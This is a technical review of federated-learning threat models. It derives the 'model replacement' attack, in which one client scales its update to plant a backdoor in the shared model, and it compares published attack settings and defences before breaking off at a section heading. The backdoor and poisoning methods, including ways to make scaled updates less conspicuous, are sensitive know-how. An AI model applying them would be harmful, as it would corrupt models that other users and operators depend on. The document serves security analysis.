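# Threat models for attacks on federated learning: one-time participation, control of local training, and altered label distributions

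## Federated learning and the parts of a threat model

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks. A central server sends the clients the current shared model, called the global model. Each client trains it on its own data and sends back the result, and the server combines the results. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method at Google for data such as typed messages and photographs, which are useful for training but often too private to collect. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) reported that Google was using the method in its Gboard keyboard and Apple was using it to detect the phrase "Hey Siri".

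The server in federated learning cannot see its clients' training data, which protects the data but also creates a security problem. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* that existing frameworks also do not verify that a client has trained correctly. Someone who controls a client can therefore send back an update that damages the global model or plants hidden behavior in it. Researchers have published many such attacks, each with a threat model that describes what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Readers can use the threat model to judge whether a real attacker could carry out the attack, since even one that works every time in an experiment may be impossible in practice.

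### One round of training

Avent and colleagues divide a typical round into five steps. First, the server selects some of the eligible clients; a phone might be eligible only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi. The server then sends the selected clients the current model and a training program. Each client runs the program on its own data. The server gathers the results, often leaving out slow clients. Finally, it updates the global model.

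The standard rule for the arithmetic is Federated Averaging, or FedAvg, which comes from McMahan and colleagues. Write wₜ for the parameters of the global model at the start of round t, and nₖ for the number of training examples on client k. The client copies wₜ and takes a small batch b of its examples. It computes the gradient of its error on that batch, which shows how the error changes as each parameter changes, and moves the parameters a short way in the direction that lowers the error:

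w ← w − η∇ℓ(w; b)

Here ℓ is the error and η is the learning rate, which scales the step. The client goes through all its data E times in batches of B examples, so it takes about E·nₖ/B steps. With 500 examples, batches of 50 and five passes, that makes 50 steps. The client's update, Δₖ, is the model it ends up with minus the model it received. The server adds the weighted average of the updates to the global model:

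wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + Σₖ (nₖ/n) Δₖ

The sum runs over the clients selected in that round, and n is the number of examples they hold between them.

The server prescribes η, E and B, and honest clients comply, but the server's formula contains only Δₖ and nₖ, which both come from the client. A client that trained with ten times the prescribed learning rate, or twice the prescribed number of passes, returns an update of the same form as everyone else's.

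Some researchers average without weights. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' version, the server multiplies the unweighted sum of the updates by g/N, where N is the total number of clients and g is a global learning rate. If m clients take part and g = N/m, the new global model is the average of the m local models. Weighting by data size lets a client gain influence by lying about how much data it has. If nine honest clients hold 100 examples each and an attacker reports 900, the attacker's update makes up half of a weighted average but only a tenth of an unweighted one.

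### Phones and institutions

Federated learning has two main forms: cross-device, which runs on very many phones or other small devices, and cross-silo, which runs among a few institutions. An attacker's prospects differ greatly between them. The typical figures below come from Avent and colleagues.

| | Cross-device | Cross-silo |
|---|---|---|
| Number of clients | a million to ten billion devices | 2 to 100 institutions |
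| Clients in one round | 50 to 5,000 | most or all |
| How often one client takes part | probably once at most while a model trains | possibly in every round |
| Clients that drop out of a round | 5% or more | few |
| Can the server address a particular client? | no | yes |

The same authors note that an attacker with a single client may be insignificant among phones but have an enormous impact among institutions. *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (2025), an interview study of people who work on cross-silo federated learning, reports that the best-known production systems are cross-device.

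Many experiments match neither the cross-silo nor the cross-device column. A common simulation has 100 clients, of which the server picks ten at random in each round. This combines the population size of a large cross-silo system with the sampling of a cross-device one, and each client participates about once every ten rounds. A phone among hundreds of millions would participate far less often, so a reader should first check the total number of clients (N) and the number selected per round.

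### Data that differ from client to client

Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) when every example is drawn independently from the same source. Federated data are almost never IID, since one person's typing or one hospital's patients do not represent the whole population. Avent and colleagues list several ways in which clients' data can differ. The inputs may differ, as when people write the same word with different strokes. The same label may go with different-looking inputs (parked cars in winter have snow on them only in some places), or the same input may have different labels. Clients may hold very different amounts of data. The label distribution, which is the share of each class among a client's examples, may also differ. For example, kangaroos appear in photographs taken in Australia or at zoos, but rarely in photographs taken elsewhere.

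Most experiments with artificially non-IID data vary the mix of labels between clients. The researcher splits an ordinary dataset unevenly among the clients, usually with a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random shares that add up to one. Its parameter α sets how uneven the shares are. A client may hold little besides one or two classes when α is low, and every client's label distribution approaches the overall one as α increases.

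This variety makes malicious updates somewhat harder to detect. Honest updates already point in different directions, so an unusual update may come from an honest client with unusual data. Several proposed defences assume that all clients draw their data from the same distribution, which Bagdasaryan and colleagues call explicitly false for federated learning.

### What attacks aim at, and how they get in

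An untargeted attack lowers the model's overall accuracy. A backdoor leaves ordinary accuracy mostly unchanged but makes the model give an output the attacker chose on certain inputs. The trigger may be an artificial mark, such as a small white patch, that someone has to add to each image. It may also be a natural feature. In one example from Bagdasaryan and colleagues, an image classifier classifies every car that has a racing stripe as a bird, and nobody needs to alter the picture.

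*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2022) argues that an untargeted attack can be as subtle and as hard to notice as a targeted one. If a handwriting model could have reached 85% accuracy and an attack holds it at 80%, the operator has no benchmark that would reveal the loss, and every user gets a less accurate model. The two goals also overlap. An attack that ruins accuracy for everyone except a small group of clients is formally untargeted but resembles a targeted one.

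Attackers also differ in what they can alter. Data poisoning changes only the client's training data and leaves the training to the official software. Model poisoning changes the training procedure or the update itself. Because poisoned data also change the update, Avent and colleagues treat data poisoning as a special case of model poisoning. They conjecture that model poisoning is provably stronger, though they knew of no formal statement of this. Shejwalkar and colleagues give a small example of why it should be stronger. The function max(x, y) has a gradient of either 0 or 1 with respect to each input, whatever the data, so an attacker who controls only the data cannot produce a gradient of 7, while one who writes the update directly can enter any number.

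Data poisoning is the weaker method, but it needs less access. A data poisoner does not have to break into the device's software, so Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that such an attacker could reach about ten times as many clients.

### What the author of a threat model has to state

Shejwalkar and colleagues sort the assumptions into the attacker's objective, knowledge and capability. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same division in its critique of the field. The division is a good base, although some of the categories need more detail than the original scheme gives them.

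**Goal.** The scheme describes an attacker's goal by three properties. The first is whether the attacker wants to violate integrity, so that specially prepared inputs get past the model, or availability, so that the service fails for ordinary users. The second is whether the attack concerns particular inputs or all of them, and the third is whether the attacker needs one specific wrong answer or would accept any. An untargeted attack violates availability on all inputs, and usually any wrong answer will do. A backdoor with an artificial trigger violates integrity, since it can affect any input, but only after someone has added the trigger.

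**Knowledge of the global model.** The scheme has two values here, "whitebox" for an attacker who can read the model's parameters and outputs, and "nobox" for one who can read neither. Researchers differ on which is normal because they have different attackers in mind. Avent and colleagues say that attackers in federated learning can generally see the parameters, because the server sends the model to every participant. Shejwalkar and colleagues call nobox the most practical setting. Although the model is sent to the phone, someone who only owns the phone or feeds it data cannot read the copy in training without breaking into the software. Trying out the keyboard does not reveal that copy's outputs either, because a different model makes the suggestions. An attacker whose client took part some time ago falls between the two values, with an out-of-date copy of the model.

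**Knowledge of other clients.** An attacker may know only the data on the clients it controls, or the data on all clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues dismiss the second case as impractical. Knowledge of other clients' updates is a separate assumption. Some attacks require it because they start from the average of the honest updates and push it in a harmful direction. Chen and colleagues object that such an attacker would have to wait for the slowest honest client to finish, then compute its own update and submit it before the round closes.

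Threat models differ on whether the attacker knows how the server combines updates. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that it does, while *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark suite for backdoor attacks, assumes that it does not. The difference may be smaller in practice. All 14 platforms that Chen and colleagues surveyed offer FedAvg, and the survey lists no security guarantee for 11 of them, so an attacker who guesses that the server averages updates will often be right.

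Labels such as "white-box" and "black-box" cannot replace these three entries because their meanings vary between papers. In *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* (2025), "white-box" means that the attacker knows other clients' updates. In *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), "black-box" means that the attacker does not know how the server selects clients or combines updates, but fully controls its own clients, including their learning rate. An attacker who has broken into a few phones and knows nothing about the server or the other clients is "whitebox" for Shejwalkar and colleagues but "black-box" in both 2025 papers.

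**Access and local powers.** The scheme only distinguishes data poisoning from model poisoning. Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe model poisoning more exactly. Their attacker controls the local training data and the training procedure, including the learning rate and the number of passes. It can also alter the finished model before submitting it and change its methods from round to round. It does not control the server's rule for combining updates or anything honest clients do. These powers should have separate entries because a defence may remove one and leave the others. For instance, a server that limits the size of updates reduces the effect of scaling up a finished update, but does not stop a client from training on mislabelled pictures.

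Researchers usually give the **number of clients** an attacker controls as a percentage. Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) use 20% in their tests in *Decoding FL Defenses* and call that a common benchmark. The percentage means little without the total number of clients. To control 20% of the clients, an attacker would have to break into ten hospitals in a network of 50, but would need a very large botnet if the clients were the users of a popular keyboard app.

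**Participation.** An attacker can control clients without getting them into a training round. In *SoK*, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) examined 19 studies of attacks in which several malicious clients cooperate, and found that most report how many clients the attacker controls but not how many malicious updates reach the server. They propose that studies instead report a budget: the number of malicious clients, the number of malicious updates submitted, the number of poisoned examples used to produce them, the total weight of those updates in the averages, and the total number of trigger pixels.

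Experiments by Lian and colleagues show why a threat model should separate the number of attackers from the number of malicious updates they deliver. They tested the distributed backdoor attack, which splits a trigger into pieces and gives each malicious client one piece. Most of its reported advantage over a single attacker with the whole trigger came from the extra attackers, because the usual comparison set four attackers against one. When the larger group also used the whole trigger, adding attackers raised the attack success rate by between 7.5 and 83.4 percentage points on average, depending on the configuration. In one setting with scaled updates, a single attacker who injected four times came within 6.1 points of four attackers. The experiments cover image classifiers with patch triggers under FedAvg, so the size of these effects may not carry over to text. Studies in any setting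 could still confuse the number of attackers with the number of updates delivered.

**Coordination.** Avent and colleagues also ask whether malicious clients can work together, either within one round or by passing information from past participants to future ones. An attack that needs several clients to act in the same round assumes that they can communicate and that they happen to be selected together.

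### Eight combinations, of which two survive

Shejwalkar and colleagues fix the attacker's goal as untargeted and assume it knows only the data of its own clients. They then vary three things: whether the attacker poisons models or data, whether it sees the global model, and whether it works "offline", preparing everything once before training starts, or "online", adapting repeatedly during training. These choices give eight threat models, and they reject six.

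| What the attacker poisons | Sees the global model? | Timing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | no | fixed in advance | rejected: control of the device already reveals the model |
| Model | no | adaptive | rejected: control of the device already reveals the model |
| Model | yes | fixed in advance | rejected: this attacker could adapt, and would do better |
| Model | yes | adaptive | **kept** |
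| Data | no | fixed in advance | **kept** |
| Data | no | adaptive | rejected: there is nothing to adapt to |
| Data | yes | fixed in advance | rejected: this attacker could poison the model instead |
| Data | yes | adaptive | rejected: this attacker could poison the model instead |

The two remaining threat models are data poisoning fixed in advance by an attacker who cannot see the model, and adaptive model poisoning by one who can. Naming them in words is safest because the paper numbers its threat models T1 to T8 but swaps the numbers of these two between its text and its table. The paper rejects the other whitebox cases partly because of the effort they require. In a cross-device system, only the selected clients receive the latest model, so an attacker would have to compromise a great many devices to see it in most rounds. An attacker who had done so could poison updates directly and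 would have little reason to use a weaker attack.

This reasoning seems sound for untargeted attacks on phones, but it is weaker elsewhere. The case against adaptive data poisoning without sight of the model assumes that an attacker adapts to the model, but a backdoor attacker may not need to. Someone who types the same planted phrase into a keyboard app every week for months poisons data repeatedly without seeing the model, which is neither "once before training" nor "adaptive". In a cross-silo system, an employee of a participating hospital might be able to read the model that arrives each round and edit the local records, yet be unable to change the training software. The table excludes this combination, data poisoning with sight of the model, on the ground that the attacker could do something stronger.

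The scheme also doesn't distinguish attacks by the number of rounds an attacker participates in. Adaptive model poisoning would include both an attacker who breaks into one phone, waits for the server to select it and submits a single carefully fitted update, and an attacker who poisons every round for a month.

### The same attack under different assumptions

These gaps matter because researchers fill them in differently, as Dao and colleagues found. Some papers on backdoors test single-shot attacks, in which the attacker takes part in only one round and scales up its update. Others have an attacker return at fixed intervals, or include all the attackers in every round of an attack window. Papers also differ in whether they use weighted averaging, and in their learning rates, number of local passes and share of poisoned examples. The Dirichlet parameter α is 0.2 in one paper, 0.5 in several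 and 0.9 in others.

The term "single-shot attack" can refer to different attackers. Bagdasaryan and colleagues use it for an attack in which the server selects one attacker in one round. Dao and colleagues use it for their own runs in which "all malicious clients" participate in only one round, and they let the attacker control 10% of the clients.

To test how much the participation pattern matters, Dao and colleagues repeated the distributed backdoor attack under FedAvg with randomly selected clients. They gave the split trigger as many pixels as an ordinary one and averaged the success rate over the last 30 rounds of the attack. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, the distributed attack reached 37.8% and the ordinary one 58.2%. On FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters sorted by writer, the rates were 0.2% and 65.2%. The original study had found the distributed attack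 to be better, but in its experiments all the attackers took part together. When they restored similar conditions, the distributed attack became stronger and lasted longer. Much of the reversal therefore comes from the participation pattern, a detail of the experimental setup that many readers would skip.

Threat models also differ in whether the malicious clients all train on the same data, a choice that Dao and colleagues say researchers have largely ignored. They tested Neurotoxin and Chameleon, two methods meant to make a backdoor last, with shared and separate datasets, and found that the effect of both depends on whether the data is shared. According to them, clients with different data produce malicious updates that point in different directions, so the poison spreads over more of the model and honest training overwrites it more easily. Sharing data is easy in a simulation, where one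 machine runs all the clients. In a real deployment, the attacker has to copy a dataset onto every compromised device, and the threat model should state that requirement.

An attack's code can also give the attacker powers that the written threat model doesn't include. The published implementation of A3FL, for example, allowed poisoned images to contain pixel values outside the valid range, and the attack performed markedly worse once Dao and colleagues corrected this.

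### Three assumptions that need separate scrutiny

Three attacker powers recur in attack papers, often described in only half a sentence, and the scheme of Shejwalkar and colleagues leaves all three unspecified.

The assumption that the attacker injects its poison only once may be the only realistic one in a cross-device system, but it doesn't specify in which round the injection happens or who chooses that round.

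The attacker sets its own learning rate and number of local training steps. This requires model poisoning, because the official software would train with the server's settings.

The attacker changes the label distribution of its training data. This may require no access beyond the data itself, but the attacker also needs examples of the labels it lacks and some idea of which distribution to aim for. If the attacker adds more examples than it removes, nₖ rises, which increases the weight of its update under weighted averaging.

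Liu, Hu and Shu (2022), in *Technical Report*, make all three assumptions. Their malicious clients may take part in training many times but have only one chance to inject a backdoor. These clients choose their own learning rate and local steps, and they adjust the number of examples of each label by using public datasets, altered copies of existing images or selective sampling. Liu, Hu and Shu argue that changing the label distribution is practical because an attacker can easily do it while preparing its data. They adopt the assumption that attackers control the training process from earlier work by Bagdasaryan and colleagues.

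## Injecting a backdoor with a single update

The server averages an attacker's single poisoned update with many honest ones, so a client that trains on poisoned data but otherwise follows the rules barely changes the global model. Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed that a single client can overcome this by scaling up its update before sending it. Their method, model replacement, underlies most of the attacks that researchers call "single-shot", although the term refers to several different attacks.

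### Why poisoned training alone fails

Suppose a malicious client mixes mislabelled trigger images into its data, trains as usual and ends up with a model that contains the backdoor. If the server takes a plain average of ten clients' updates, the malicious update moves the global model only a tenth of the way towards the backdoored model, while the nine honest updates move it in other directions. This weakening of a malicious update by averaging is called dilution. It usually leaves much less than a tenth of the backdoor's effect, because a classifier changes its answer only once the attacker's label scores higher than the correct one.

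Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (*Non-Cooperative Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, 2024) measured the effect with 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. They placed one attacker in one round after the model had converged, and tried eight triggers of 24 pixels each. The table gives the average attack success rate with an unscaled update and with an update multiplied by 100.

| Dataset | Ordinary update | Update × 100 |
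|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.35% | 98.94% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 2.69% | 99.82% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 1.68% | 99.82% |
| Tiny-ImageNet (photographs, 200 classes) | 0.07% | 99.70% |

The scaled results for CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST are identical for all eight triggers, which looks like a copying error. The other two datasets show the same jump, so the conclusion probably stands.

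An attacker can also overcome dilution by participating repeatedly, but one limited to a single round needs a different method. When Nguyen and colleagues had an attacker submit ordinary updates in every round for 200 rounds, its success rate on CIFAR-10 averaged 85.86%.

### Deriving model replacement

Bagdasaryan and colleagues start from the unweighted averaging rule:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + (g/N) Σₖ Δₖ

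As before, g is the server's global learning rate and N is the total number of clients. The server multiplies every update by g/N, which can be called the global step.

The attacker has trained a backdoored model x and wants it to become the next global model. Write Δₐ for the attacker's update and H for the sum of the honest updates. The attacker needs

x = wₜ + (g/N)(Δₐ + H)

and solving for its own update gives

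Δₐ = (N/g)(x − wₜ) − H.

The attacker can compute the first term, since it received wₜ from the server and trained x itself. It cannot see H, so it leaves H out and sends

Δₐ = γ(x − wₜ), with γ = N/g.

This γ is the scaling factor, which the paper writes as n/η. Putting the update back into the averaging rule shows what the attacker gets:

wₜ₊₁ = x + (g/N)H

The new global model is the attacker's model plus the honest clients' contribution, (g/N)H. Bagdasaryan and colleagues justify ignoring H by arguing that honest updates nearly cancel as the global model converges. Early in training, all clients are teaching the model the same common patterns, so their updates add up. Later, the updates mostly reflect the peculiarities of each client's data and point in different directions. The attack can succeed without this cancellation as long as (g/N)H is too small to destroy the backdoor, which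 a small global step can ensure even when the honest updates agree.

*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz et al., 2019) derives the same attack for FedAvg weighted by data size. The scaling factor is the total number of examples in the round, divided by the product of the server's learning rate and the attacker's number of examples. With ten equal clients and a server learning rate of 1, the factor is 10. For the attacker described earlier that claimed half of all the examples, it falls to 2. An attacker that overstates its example count can therefore get part of the scaling from the server's weighting and send a much smaller update.

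### A worked example on one weight

In this example, a model has a single weight with a global value of 2.00. The attacker wants to change it to 2.30, and nine honest clients each send an update of +0.10. The table compares a server that uses a global step of 1/100 with one that takes the plain mean of the ten updates.

| | Global step of 1/100, γ = 100 | Plain mean of ten, γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
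| Attacker's update | 100 × 0.30 = 30 | 10 × 0.30 = 3 |
| Sum of honest updates | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Change to the global weight | 30.9 / 100 = 0.309 | 3.9 / 10 = 0.39 |
| New global weight | 2.309 | 2.39 |
| New global weight without scaling | 2.012 | 2.12 |

Without scaling, dilution reduces the attacker's contribution to 0.003 under the first server and 0.03 under the second. With scaling, the attacker contributes exactly 0.30 under both. The new weight exceeds 2.30 because the honest clients add 0.009 under the first server and 0.09 under the second. Their updates all have the same sign here, so they do not cancel. If five had sent +0.10 and four −0.10, the new weight would have been 2.301 and 2.31, respectively.

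A factor of 100 is therefore no stronger than a factor of 10 when each exactly offsets its server's step. If the two factors were swapped, the factor of 100 with the plain mean would push the weight to 5.09, while the factor of 10 with the global step of 1/100 would move it only to 2.039. Two papers can be compared by multiplying each scaling factor by the weight that the server gives one update, where a product of 1 means full replacement.

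Published settings need this check because papers define the server's learning rate differently. Bagdasaryan and colleagues divide by all 100 clients and use a rate of 1 for CIFAR-10. *DBA* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the distributed backdoor attack, divides by the ten selected clients and uses a rate of 0.1. Both servers give each update a weight of 1/100, so both papers use a scaling factor of 100. Nguyen and colleagues also use 100, but their stated rate of 0.01 and mean over ten clients would require 1,000. Some papers also invert the ratio. *DBA* defines γ as η/N, which would shrink the update, and *Beyond Traditional Threats* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the server's step as n/η.

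### The original single-shot experiments

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested the attack on image classification and word prediction. For image classification, they divided the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 unevenly among 100 clients (α = 0.9), and the server picked ten clients at random in each round. The attacker wanted the model to classify certain cars as birds: green cars, cars with racing stripes, or cars in front of a vertically striped wall. The dataset contains only 30, 21 and 12 such images, respectively. The researchers held back three of each kind for testing and gave the rest to the attacker, so no honest client had a correctly labelled example. Each of the attacker's training batches contained 20 backdoor images and 44 ordinary ones, to keep its model accurate on the main task.

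The word-prediction experiment used 83,293 Reddit users as clients, each with 150 to 500 posts in a single month, and 100 took part in each round. The attacker wanted the model to complete a particular sentence with a chosen word, such as "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". The attacker replaced the end of ordinary text sequences with the trigger sentence and trained the model only on the final word, which taught it the backdoor while changing little else.

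The scaling factor was 100 in both tasks. The researchers ran 100 rounds and let a single malicious client take part in one of them, after five clean rounds. A real attacker cannot choose its round. The attack success rate, which the paper calls backdoor accuracy, jumped to almost 100% in the next global model and then declined gradually. Accuracy on the main task did not fall. The baseline attacker, which poisoned its training data but did not scale its update, failed to introduce the backdoor.

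Replacement also worked with an artificial trigger, a pattern of pixels. The baseline's backdoor accuracy stayed at 10%, the rate expected by chance because a tenth of the images are birds. In another test, a single update carried ten sentence backdoors. Each reached at least 90% backdoor accuracy, and accuracy on the main task fell by less than 1%.

These results show that one update can be enough to inject a backdoor, but the conditions favoured the attacker. The image test used 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of three photographs, so a success rate near 100% is weak evidence that the backdoor works on striped cars in general. The honest clients also had no examples that could correct the backdoor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues say that the attack still succeeds when honest clients hold similar images, but that the backdoor fades faster. Sun and colleagues tested the harder case, in which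 honest clients hold correctly labelled examples of the targeted inputs.

The attacker also needs different amounts of data for different backdoors. For the car backdoors, the attacker used 640 ordinary images, as many as an honest client. The pixel-pattern backdoor required 20,000, or 40% of the whole training set, because with fewer the model classified most inputs as birds. A threat model that gives the attacker only one client's data would not cover the pixel-pattern experiment. Sun and colleagues also assume that the attacker has a set of ordinary examples from the true distribution, but acknowledge that these may be harder to obtain in practice.

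### Which backdoors last

Scaling overcomes dilution in the round of the attack. Honest clients go on training afterwards, and their updates can gradually overwrite the backdoor.

In the experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the striped-wall backdoor worked better than the one for green cars. They hypothesize that green cars are closer to the honest clients' own images, so honest training changes the same parts of the model more often. Similarly, backdoors in the word predictor faded sooner when the trigger was a common phrase, such as "like driving", or when the ending was a fairly rare word, such as "Jeep". Even such a weak backdoor stayed effective for more than 20 rounds. Backdoors that paired an unusual trigger phrase with a common ending lasted longer, probably because honest clients rarely type the phrase and the model already predicts the ending easily.

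This is partly because word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent individual words, make up 94% of the word predictor's parameters, and a client updates only the embeddings of words in its own data. If the trigger contains rare words, few honest clients change the parameters that encode it.

The success rate of the image backdoors fell soon after the injection and then rose again. Bagdasaryan and colleagues attribute this to the attacker's low learning rate, which produces a backdoored model very close to the current global one. Most models around it lack the backdoor, so the first honest updates move the global model to one without it. Further training often leads back to a backdoored model, because the attack has already moved the global model in that direction. Nguyen and colleagues saw a similar recovery on CIFAR-10, where success climbed back to nearly 70% after 100 rounds.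 On their other three datasets it fell towards zero, so a durability result from CIFAR-10 alone may be misleading.

The size of the server's step also affects how long a backdoor lasts. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, ten clients each had a weight of 1/100, so an honest round moved the model only a tenth of the way towards the average local model. In the Reddit experiments, the global learning rate was 800 and 100 clients took part, so an honest round moved the model about 96% of the way. The scaling factor was about 100 in both, but an honest round covered nearly ten times as much of the distance on Reddit.

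Dao and colleagues tested how the server's learning rate affects an attacker that takes part repeatedly. The model learned the backdoor more slowly at a low rate than at a high one, but also forgot it more slowly after the attack stopped. A single-shot attacker should be able to offset the slower learning with a larger scaling factor and still benefit from the slower forgetting. Results on how long a single-shot backdoor lasts are therefore hard to interpret without the server's learning rate.

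### Three meanings of "single-shot"

In the original sense of "single-shot", one client attacks in one round, so the global model receives one poisoned update in total.

Other researchers use "single-shot" to mean that all malicious clients attack in the same round. In *CRFL* (2021), which proposes a defence with provable guarantees, each malicious client attacks only once, and all of them perform model replacement together. Dao and colleagues describe their single-shot runs in similar terms, with 10% of all clients malicious. Their CIFAR-10 setup has 100 clients and ten per round, so ten malicious clients in the same round would leave no honest update to overcome. Their handwriting dataset has 3,550 clients and 30 per round, so 355 malicious clients cannot fit into one round, and the description must be incomplete for at least that dataset.

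In the third usage, several clients each send one poisoned update, but in different rounds. Xie and colleagues use "single-shot" for an attack in which four attackers inject the four pieces of a trigger into MNIST training in rounds 12, 14, 16 and 18. Liu, Zhang and colleagues prefer the single-shot setting, which they call "more pragmatic" because a server that picks clients at random is unlikely to select malicious ones in many consecutive rounds. Their attack uses 14 malicious clients and 14 poisoned rounds.

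| Source | Malicious updates | Rounds in which they arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Bagdasaryan and colleagues | 1 | 1 |
| *CRFL* | one from each malicious client | 1 |
| Xie and colleagues | 4 | 4 |
| Liu, Zhang and colleagues | 14 | 14 |

Only the first two usages describe an attack confined to one round. In the third, each malicious client attacks once, but the global model receives poisoned updates repeatedly.

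Xie and colleagues report that, 50 rounds after the attack on MNIST, the distributed backdoor still had a success rate of 89%, compared with 21% for a single attacker with the whole trigger. The two attacks used a similar total number of trigger pixels, but the distributed attack made four scaled injections and the single attacker made one, an imbalance that Lian and colleagues pointed out. Liu, Zhang and colleagues later tested the effect of extra rounds by spreading the same number of poisoned pixels over 14 rounds instead of four, and the backdoor lasted longer. Some of the advantage that Xie and colleagues attribute to splitting the trigger may therefore come from injecting more often.

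After 120 rounds, the attack by Liu, Zhang and colleagues had a success rate of 57.78% on a set of traffic signs, compared with 0.95% for the distributed attack, which had only four poisoned rounds. Their controls suggest that both the new triggers and the additional poisoned rounds contributed to the difference.

Separate injections do not always reinforce one another. Nguyen and colleagues had up to eight independent attackers attack once each, ten rounds apart, each with its own trigger and target class. Every backdoor reached a success rate of nearly 100% when it was injected and had almost disappeared by the next attack. On Tiny-ImageNet, the final model scored 99.3% on the last attacker's trigger and zero on the other seven, but its accuracy on the main task was 0.5%. With 200 classes, a model that gives every image the same label would produce this pattern, so a high attack success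 rate is evidence of a backdoor only if the model still works on ordinary inputs.

### What the attacker has to know

To calculate γ exactly, the attacker needs the total number of clients and the global learning rate (n and η in the paper's notation). If the server takes a plain mean, the attacker instead needs the number of clients in the round. If the server takes a weighted average, the attacker needs the total number of examples in the round and the server's learning rate. The basic training procedure does not require the server to tell clients any of these figures.

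Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggest that an attacker who does not know the server's settings could increase the scaling factor in each round and measure how well the backdoor works. This is sensible for an attacker who takes part repeatedly, but an attacker with only one chance cannot use it. A threat model that combines a single injection with an exact scaling factor should specify how the attacker learned the server's settings.

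A rough guess at the correct factor may be enough. Using half the correct factor moves the global model about halfway to the attacker's target. In the one-weight example with a global step of 1/100, a factor of 50 gives 2.159. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested different factors on word prediction, where the correct value was 100. The attack's success rate was 100% at that value and remained high at lower ones. A low guess also keeps the submitted model closer to the global model and improves its performance on the main task.

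The scaling factor must have a lower limit, because an unscaled update fails. *Curse or Redemption?* (2021), a study of how differences between clients' data affect attacks, tried factors of 5 and 10. Attack success improved only slightly, and the model's accuracy fell. The study describes scaling "the weights of the models", which may not be the same operation as model replacement, where the attacker scales the difference between their model and the global one. In the one-weight example, multiplying the difference by 10 gives a submitted weight of 2.00 + 3.00 = 5.00, while multiplying the attacker's whole weight of 2.30 by 10 gives 23.

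Evidence is mixed on whether an attacker can safely overestimate the scaling factor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that factors above the correct value did not break the word predictor's accuracy, and concluded that the attacker has room to experiment. Liu, Zhang and colleagues found on MNIST and CIFAR-10 that attack success rose with the factor, levelled off and eventually dropped to 0%, because very large updates destabilised the model. Word predictors may tolerate overestimates better than image classifiers, or the two groups may have tested different ranges. An attacker with one attempt and poor information about the correct value would do better to guess low.

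### Is such a large update realistic?

In the one-weight example, the attacker sends an update of 30 while every honest client sends 0.10. Many researchers regard this difference in size as the main weakness of model replacement. *More is Better (Mostly)* (2022), a study of backdoors in models that learn from graphs, tests only multi-shot attacks because anomaly detection can filter out heavily scaled updates. Xie and colleagues also leave single-shot attacks out of their tests against defences because scaling makes these attacks easier to detect.

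Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory*, call model replacement "less realistic" and say that doing it undetected typically requires high-privilege access and precise control over the aggregation process. The second requirement is too strong, because the attacker in the derivation controls nothing on the server. It multiplies its own update, which requires control of its own client and a rough idea of the server's settings. Getting access to the client's training software is a real obstacle, but it applies to all model poisoning, whether or not the update is scaled.

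Wehbi and colleagues cite Shejwalkar and colleagues in support, but that paper studies untargeted attacks and keeps adaptive model poisoning as one of its two practical threat models. It does support the narrower objection that breaking into many clients is expensive and that a simple limit on the size of updates protects well against the attacks tested.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already answered the point about detection. Federated learning can use secure aggregation, which shows the server only the sum of the updates, so the server cannot examine any client's update for anomalies or trace a malicious one to its sender. They argue that this makes the attack easier. *Curse or Redemption?* argues the opposite, that privacy mechanisms make scaling difficult in practice, and cites work on both secure aggregation and differential privacy. Differentially private training usually shrinks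 large updates before adding noise, which directly counters scaling, but secure aggregation by itself only hides the individual updates.

The reply does not apply to a server that receives individual updates, as Dao and colleagues assume in their benchmark. Even with secure aggregation, the server still sees the sum. In the one-weight example that sum would be 30.9, whereas ten honest clients would produce about 1. The server could not identify the attacker, but it could notice that the sum was too large and discard the round. Sun and colleagues also point to range proofs, a cryptographic technique that would let a client prove its update is within a permitted size without revealing the update. They considered range proofs compatible with secure aggregation in principle, though an efficient implementation was still an open research problem in 2019.

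The attacker can also make its update less conspicuous by choosing a rarer trigger and a more common target word. Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured the size of the update needed for different sentence backdoors at a factor of 80. It was 89.5 when the sentence ended in "is palatable", 53.3 for "is delicious" and 26.7 for "tastes delicious". The size therefore fell by more than two thirds without any special technique for evading detection.

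Researchers still disagree about how seriously to take the attack. *CARVY-FL* (2026), which proposes a voting-based defence, takes a backdoor combined with model replacement as its primary threat model. It calls the attack difficult to detect because the model's standard performance hardly changes. Wehbi and colleagues focus instead on the size of the update. Both views can be right, since an operator who tests only the finished model's accuracy would probably miss the attack, while one who can inspect each update would have a good chance of catching it.

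## How often an attacker is selected, and when

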